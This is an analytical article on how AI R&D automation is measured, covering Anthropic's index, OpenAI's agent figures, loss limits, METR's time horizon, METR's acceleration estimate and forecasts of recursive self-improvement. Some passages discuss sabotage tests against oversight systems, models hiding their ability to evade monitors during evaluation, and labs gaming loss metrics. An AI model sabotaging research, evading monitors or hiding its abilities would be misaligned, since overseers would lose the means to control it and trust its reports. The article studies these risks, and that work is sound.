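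OpenAI's evidence comes from how its researchers use coding agents, including how much code they contribute, how many experiments they run and how often the agents succeed. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This suggests that a task lasting several days would usually need a good deal of help, but it doesn't contradict the announcement, because an intern works under direction.

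OpenAI's figure of almost half covers only tasks that staff gave to agents and that the agents completed, while Anthropic's 26% covers all of its AI R&D work, including work nobody would give to an agent. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents do almost half of their work unaided, or that OpenAI is well ahead of Anthropic.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 tasks of four to eight hours. Staff give 200 of them to agents, which complete 120, including 50 without any help. Those 50 are 42% of the completed tasks, 25% of the delegated tasks and 5% of all the tasks. OpenAI's statistic is similar in kind to the 42% figure, and Anthropic's is closer to the 5% figure.

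The two companies also use different thresholds. A person may correct Claude's course at AL4, so a task with one intervention could still count as work that Claude "leads". A task could be only AL3 even if the agent needed no intervention, because the agent might have been following a researcher's detailed plan. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing what staff delegate and how detailed their instructions are.

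OpenAI updated its figures in November. Agents were finishing 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The 46% figure can't show a trend since September because it covers shorter tasks and counts failures.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a lab's agents did equal numbers of each, their overall success rate would be 52%. If staff then gave them four checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Anthropic avoids this problem by using a fixed basket of tasks.

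OpenAI itself cautions that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with these metrics.

### Fourteen metrics from academic researchers

In March 2026, six months before Anthropic published its three measurements, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, in four groups, for tracking the automation of AI R&D. They wanted to track the extent of automation and also its effects, particularly its effect on the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets.

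| Group | Examples | In Anthropic's September measurements? |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks; the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch | No |
| Survey-based | Staff estimates of how much AI helps; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | No, but the index covers similar ground to the first |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | No |
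| Organisational | Number of researchers; use of compute; compute's share of R&D spending; what AI may do without approval | Only part of the use of compute |

The proposal by Chan and colleagues has no exact counterpart to Anthropic's index. They would survey staff about how they use AI in different kinds of work, while Anthropic has a judge model read records of that work. The records cover more work than a survey could, but the judge model makes errors of its own.

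The proposal and Anthropic's measurements overlap most on the use of compute, but they track it for different purposes. The proposal would track whether a growing share of a lab's compute goes to agents working inside the company, as a sign of automation. Anthropic instead published the share that went to safety research, and its two percentages show only that agents used at most about half of all R&D compute.

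Anthropic has released some of the missing information elsewhere, such as a poll of its researchers, data on meetings and hiring, and incident reports. These would be useful for following the pace if Anthropic published them regularly alongside the index, which it has not done.

The most serious omission is the share of sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch, which Anthropic's coverage and block rates can't provide. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this by instructing a model to insert a backdoor or manipulate a result in a realistic copy of the lab's systems, then counting how often the lab notices. The test wouldn't show how often models attempt sabotage unprompted.

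Anthropic also left out the capital share, the percentage of AI R&D spending that goes to compute. A lab that spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending to run more agents and hires nobody, the share rises to 89%. Auditors could check the share from invoices and payrolls without reading any research. But a larger training run would raise it just as much as running more agents, and cheaper chips would lower it even if automation continued.

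Time-tracking software could measure how many hours researchers spend writing code, choosing experiments or checking AI's work. The data would show whether automation gives them more time for oversight or just more experiments to run, but collecting it raises privacy problems. Used alone, the data could also mislead, because the software would count an hour spent approving results without reading them as an hour of oversight.

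Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together. They would be particularly concerned if a lab was using AI for more high-stakes decisions while a growing share of the AI's work had defects. They also want labs to compare automation in safety research with automation in capabilities research. Anthropic could do this by calculating its index separately for each.

### How pretraining loss works

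Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity, which equals e^L, is another way to express the loss. It is 2 in the first case, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

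Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models gain intelligence by learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques in modern AI harness that intelligence. Understanding a program's purpose, for instance, helps a model predict its next line. Prediction is therefore a natural thing to track.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on parts of its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

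Those changes look small, and the numbers alone do not show that 0.76 is enough for new mathematics. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) took the data as evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped improving.

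Some of the shape could be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test data, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the loss if the company didn't correct for it.

### Common limits on loss

Pachocki proposes common limits that would hold until labs had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. A limit might be 0.70, for example, because overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. A lab at 0.76 would reach that limit in less than five months at the 2026 rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

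Loss has a clear advantage over compute as the basis for such a limit, because a loss limit applies however a lab reaches that loss, including through better training methods that a compute limit would not restrict. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

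*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Results are hard to compare across labs, loss doesn't correspond to specific dangers, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem with a shared set of test data. They worry more that, while the limit is in force, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a frontier model. When the limit rose, or a lab broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. They still favour the proposal, because the delay would give people time to prepare, but they would also restrict research on pretraining methods.

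### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, starting with Claude 1 in 2023. The curve includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a markedly higher score for overall ability than Fable 5.2, the strongest public Claude model. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so its values aren't comparable with OpenAI's, although the slopes are.

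Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the clearest being that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage lists several of Kaplan's examples. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
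|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. The same weakness appears with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's whole curve, arguing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress in that period came from outside pretraining.

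Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily adjust its training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test data would make its loss infinite.

Another version would be harder to notice. If one token in 1,000 contained a Z, and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion, its loss would rise by about 0.02, enough to cancel out a year of OpenAI's progress at the pre-2026 rate. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden ability returned.

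The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) notes, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Labs already invest heavily in reinforcement learning because it works so well, and the limit would give them more reason to. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a limit on loss could leave the main danger in place.

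Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI R&D. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

This would cover much of what loss misses, but the additional measures are harder to check. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's ability index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. A model that was good at evading monitors might also conceal that ability in a test. The share of work that Claude leads isn't on Kaplan's list, since it doesn't directly measure a speed-up. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that the share of the work AI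 does and how well people can monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a large set of tasks, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. The standard curve has the form

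P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

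A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably do three days of work. In March, Chan and colleagues noted that the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of 1 hour and 10 minutes, even though METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. At the same ratio, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of about 2.6 hours.

METR's trend is more reliable than its individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in those task times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the true horizon of a model measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.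 At METR's doubling rate, that is about four months of progress in either direction.

A doubling of the time horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

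The larger problem for measuring AI R&D is that the horizon depends on tasks whose answers METR can check. When METR tested work that takes judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so models may improve quickly on METR's main tasks and much more slowly at choosing a research direction.

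Tests on real work can reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

The horizon is still unusually open to outside checking. Another evaluator with the tasks and access to a public model could repeat the test, but outsiders can't repeat METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Tests of public models can't show how far ahead a lab's internal models are, though.

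### What each measure can and can't reveal

In the table below, "evaluators" means outside assessors with access to a lab's internal records.

| Measure | What it measures | Who could verify it | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of a fixed list of work that AI leads | Evaluators | Change how the judge separates AL3 from AL4 |
| Anthropic's oversight figures | How many actions monitors check and block, and how many cases reach people | Evaluators | Run agents outside the monitored platform |
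| Safety's share of compute | Safety research as a share of R&D compute | Evaluators | Relabel mixed projects as safety research |
| OpenAI's task figures | How often agents complete delegated tasks, and with how much help | Evaluators | Delegate mostly easy tasks |
| Researchers' time | Hours that people spend on each kind of work | Evaluators | Count quick approvals as oversight |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of R&D spending | Financial auditors | Move costs into or out of the R&D budget |
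| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning | Evaluators who can run the pretrained model | Make the model worse at predicting something unimportant |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | Anyone with the tasks and access to the model | Train on similar tasks, or keep the best model unreleased |

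## Does more automation mean faster progress?

Anthropic's automation index measures who does the work, not how quickly the company's models improve. Suppose an engineer and Claude used to spend two hours repairing a data pipeline together, and Claude now spends two hours repairing it alone before asking for approval. The repair has moved from AL3 to AL4, but the pipeline is down for just as long. Work can also speed up without changing level, such as when a faster model writes the same code and is directed just as closely.

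In a separate study in the autumn of 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is a bigger effect than it sounds, because greatly speeding up part of the work usually speeds up the whole by much less.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. The same rule applies to research:

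speedup = 1 / Σ (share / speed factor)

The sum covers every kind of work. The share is the fraction of total time that a kind of work used to take, and the speed factor is how many times faster that work now goes.

If 26% of a lab's work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the lab would work about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Further improvement in how Claude did that 26% could not raise the speedup.

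Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the next example includes a speed factor for that work too. The factors are invented, and treating Anthropic's percentages as shares of time is an assumption.

| Kind of work | Share of the old time | Speed factor | Time it takes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 26% | 10 | 2.6% |
| Claude collaborates | 65% | 2 | 32.5% |
| Everything else | 9% | 1 | 9% |
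| Total | 100% | | 44.1% |

The speedup is 1 / 0.441, or about 2.3. Most of the remaining time goes to work at AL3, so further gains would matter most there. If the work Claude leads took no time, the speedup would rise only to 2.4, while making the collaborative work three times as fast instead of twice as fast would raise it to 3.0.

The headline figure can therefore rise a lot without much effect on speed. If Claude had led 1% of this lab's work in February and collaborated on 90%, with the same speed factors, the speedup would already have been 1.85, so the rise from 1% to 26% would have made the lab only about 23% faster.

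Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks, which doesn't quite describe research. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. The formula leaves out the value of those extra experiments because they weren't part of the original work.

### Why limited compute reduces the effect

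More experiments also need more chips. Suppose an experiment takes two days to set up and three days to run. If Claude cuts the set-up time to almost nothing, the result arrives after about three days instead of five. Starting several experiments at once helps only if the lab has chips to spare.

Tadepalli calculates software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By this formula, researchers who worked 2.3 times as fast with the same compute would make software progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

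Software is also only one reason models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of better methods and more training compute. If each has contributed half of past growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress that is 1.6 times as fast makes models improve only about 1.3 times as fast.

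The table repeats this calculation for larger speed-ups, with compute for experiments unchanged.

| How much faster researchers work | Software progress | Overall improvement of models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (the Amdahl example) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff poll in March) | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 7.4 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times (informal staff polls in October) | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

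The October figure comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. Brinsa gives 12 as the average answer, while EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives 12 as the highest. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had put little thought into their answers. Kwa calculated a lower limit from the code that staff merged in the second quarter, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output if each line was as good as before and the code was no wordier.

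Researchers disagree about how large a speed-up in labour would double overall progress. Redwood Research guesses about 5 times. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at first, rising to perhaps 10 by the autumn, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI then has to help more to keep up the pace. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

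Anthropic's own estimate was far higher. It calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain if the observed one was fourfold. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this estimate. In the formula above, a 40-fold speed-up would make overall progress more than four times as fast. The disagreement matters because a company that expects to need a 40-fold gain can see its researchers working ten times as fast and still conclude that overall progress is far from doubling.

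### What METR examined

METR avoided much of this uncertainty by looking at how quickly the models themselves had improved. Its team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures for training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, METR learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

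METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Karpf's worry about evaluators who might want jobs at the company had some basis here, because one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through METR's assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore neither supports nor contradicts Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety research.

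METR's assessment doesn't appear to rely on the R&D Automation Index either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which doesn't include the index by name. The "AI speedup analyses" on that list might have included it, but Mowshowitz, Brinsa, Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes don't report any comment by METR on the 26%. METR's estimate is therefore largely separate evidence, although it also comes from Anthropic's data.

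Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the rate of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, it leaves out much of the work that is hardest for Claude, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

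### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is no use for following progress over several years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch's index links many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. It assumes that

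expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points more able scores about 73%, and one 30 points more able scores about 95%. That last benchmark can barely distinguish the model from a better one, so the index has to rely on harder benchmarks from then on.

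METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these methods fitted the data about equally well.

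The range is so wide partly because it depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Benchmark results show that a new model solved more problems, but not how much its ability rose. The same results could reflect a large gain if the newly solved problems are far harder than the old ones, or a small gain if they are only slightly harder.

The choice of starting point also matters. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an analysis Anthropic did in April, when Mythos Preview came out.

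| Where Anthropic split the trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| At Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Moving the split between the earlier and later periods by one model more than doubled the estimated acceleration, because one very good model then dominated the short later period. METR's estimate is more reliable because it includes about six more months of models.

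Including unreleased models makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Anthropic's previous estimates, in the documents that accompany its models, were at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own series could be the better measure of Anthropic's progress. METR did not determine which explanation was right.

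### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, this would mean that AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. METR called the guess substantially uncertain. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on the question and that Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another.

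METR also considered several other explanations for the faster progress.

| Explanation | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Confident that this is not the cause |
| Other factors unrelated to AI | Probably important in late 2025, but a minority of the acceleration by October 2026 |
| A single jump | Less plausible once unreleased models are included |
| Unusually slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 | Could make the acceleration look larger than it is |
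| Models too closely fitted to the benchmarks | Could have pushed the estimate up |

Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought the true acceleration could also be higher than its estimate. It noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes recent models harder to compare.

The automation index gives some support to METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The faster trend starts in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026. Work led by Claude therefore can't have started the acceleration, although Claude's help at lower levels may have contributed. It also takes months to turn research into a finished model, so much of the effect of Claude leading 26% of the work in August would appear only in models that Anthropic finished after METR's assessment.

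Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and labs began to focus on reinforcement learning. In a wider analysis, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and also linked that acceleration to reasoning models. A new training method could have had a similar effect in late 2025.

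The same history makes it less likely that METR chose a slow period for comparison. Its baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after the industry sped up. Anthropic could still have been slower than its competitors over those months, which would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes the competitors' models.

Tadepalli raises a different objection, about the compute that researchers use for experiments. This is separate from the compute for training models, where METR ruled out faster growth. If AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Tadepalli calculates that if it did, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration.

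The borrowed formula shows roughly why. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for the labour AI added and 36% for the extra compute.

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic could afford more chips because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But if the company bought them because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was still part of the reason for the extra compute. Someone who wants to know whether AI is driving its own development might reasonably count both AI and the chips, but someone who wants to slow progress should separate them, because a limit on experiment compute could work even if nobody limited the agents. Tadepalli draws that conclusion and favours regulation that restricts R&D compute.

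METR's finding falls well short of recursive self-improvement, because AI was still mainly helping people. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

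Readers of METR's redacted assessment can see the benchmark estimate, its confidence interval and how much it changes with the method. But Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure more on trust than any other, and it is also the figure that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

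According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company's worry about helping competitors is reasonable for information such as an estimate of how much a particular training method helped. A broad description of why METR settled on 80% rather than 40% seems less likely to help a competitor, although METR said some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered.

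METR also pointed out that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It published the criticism anyway, but a less established evaluator might not.

### The August risk report

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also criticised more than the staff survey. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D, but objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. It also recommended that Anthropic publish more leading indicators to give earlier warning.

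By August, Anthropic had updated the threshold for the automation of AI R&D in its safety policy, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The public version of the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The estimate in the private version was much closer to a twofold acceleration. Brinsa reports that the central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration.

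If Anthropic's estimate is as uncertain as METR found its own analysis to be, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that seems right. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but suggested a comfortable margin. An estimate so close to two also fits METR's view that the mid-July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

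### When Anthropic said it had met its threshold

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026 as having two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
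2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's findings nearly match both conditions. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared the new rate with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slower than Anthropic's fastest sustained period. On the second condition, an estimate of 80% easily makes AI a plausible cause, and even Tadepalli's lower share might be enough. Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

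Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, but on a different basis. In early November it said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended prospectus on 10 November it said that it had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, not on observations of its current ones.

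The day before, Anthropic had written in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

Acting on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because by the time Anthropic observed a doubling, it might already be using more capable models internally. But it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. They can test Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's forecasts for its next models are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

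## What the figures mean for forecasts of AI that builds its successor

Anthropic keeps its forecasts for its next models confidential, so outsiders who want a date for recursive self-improvement have to extend the figures it publishes. At least two forecasts from November 2026 extended the automation index, and both point to 2027. They rely on the inference that because AI is already an integral part of research at the leading companies, fully automated research is on the way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) attributes this inference to some observers.

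### How forecasters extended the index

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be "leading internal research by mid-2027". He thought near full automation was plausible by the end of that year. The forecast, which Mowshowitz quotes, is a chart and one sentence, with no formula, but Todd adds that the dates agree with those from other methods.

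The forecasters at the AI Futures Project did several calculations, including a similar one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
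|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra help that each point of AI ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
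| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate of the current acceleration | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks. Several of them extend trends from the same unusually fast months, so they would all be wrong if those months were an exception. The methods also share much of their evidence, since Anthropic supplied the data behind both the index and METR's estimate.

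Forecasts of this kind can change quickly too. Lifland and colleagues now infer an acceleration from METR's assessment. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave that acceleration less than a 4% chance. METR's assessment influenced their new forecast more than anything else, including the index.

### A line and a curve through the same two points

Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August, an average rise of about 4.2 percentage points a month. At that rate, the remaining 74 points would take 17.8 months, and the share would reach 100% in early February 2028, assuming both figures are for the middle of the month.

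Few technologies spread in a straight line. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as it runs out of room, and forecasters often describe this with a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here p is the share at AL4 and t is the number of months since February. The log-odds of the share, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount, b, every month. The steps are:

1. The log-odds were ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.60 in February and ln(0.26 / 0.74) = −1.05 in August.
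2. They therefore rose by 3.55 in six months, which makes b about 0.59.
3. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, which the curve reaches 1.05 / 0.59 = 1.8 months after August, in early October 2026.
4. A share of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which the curve reaches 5.5 months after August, around the start of February 2027.

The line and the curve fit the two published figures equally well, but they reach 90% almost ten months apart. The table adds other assumptions that are just as easy to defend.

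| Shape | February | August | Passes 50% | Passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1% | 26% | February 2027 | Late November 2027 |
| Straight line | 0.5% | 26% | February 2027 | Mid-November 2027 |
| Logistic curve | 1% | 26% | Early October 2026 | Around 1 February 2027 |
| Logistic curve | 0.5% | 26% | Late September 2026 | Early January 2027 |
| Bell curve of difficulty | 1% | 26% | Late October 2026 | March 2027 |
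| Logistic curve | 1% | 10% | Late January 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |
| Logistic curve that levels off at 60% | 1% | 26% | Mid-November 2026 | Never |

Anthropic gave the February figure only as "under 1%". Starting at 0.5% brings the logistic curve's 90% date forward by about four weeks and the straight line's by little more than a week. An error in the August figure would change the forecast much more. If the judge model had rated a fifth of AL3 work too high, the correct August share would be about 10%, and the logistic curve would reach 90% more than five months later.

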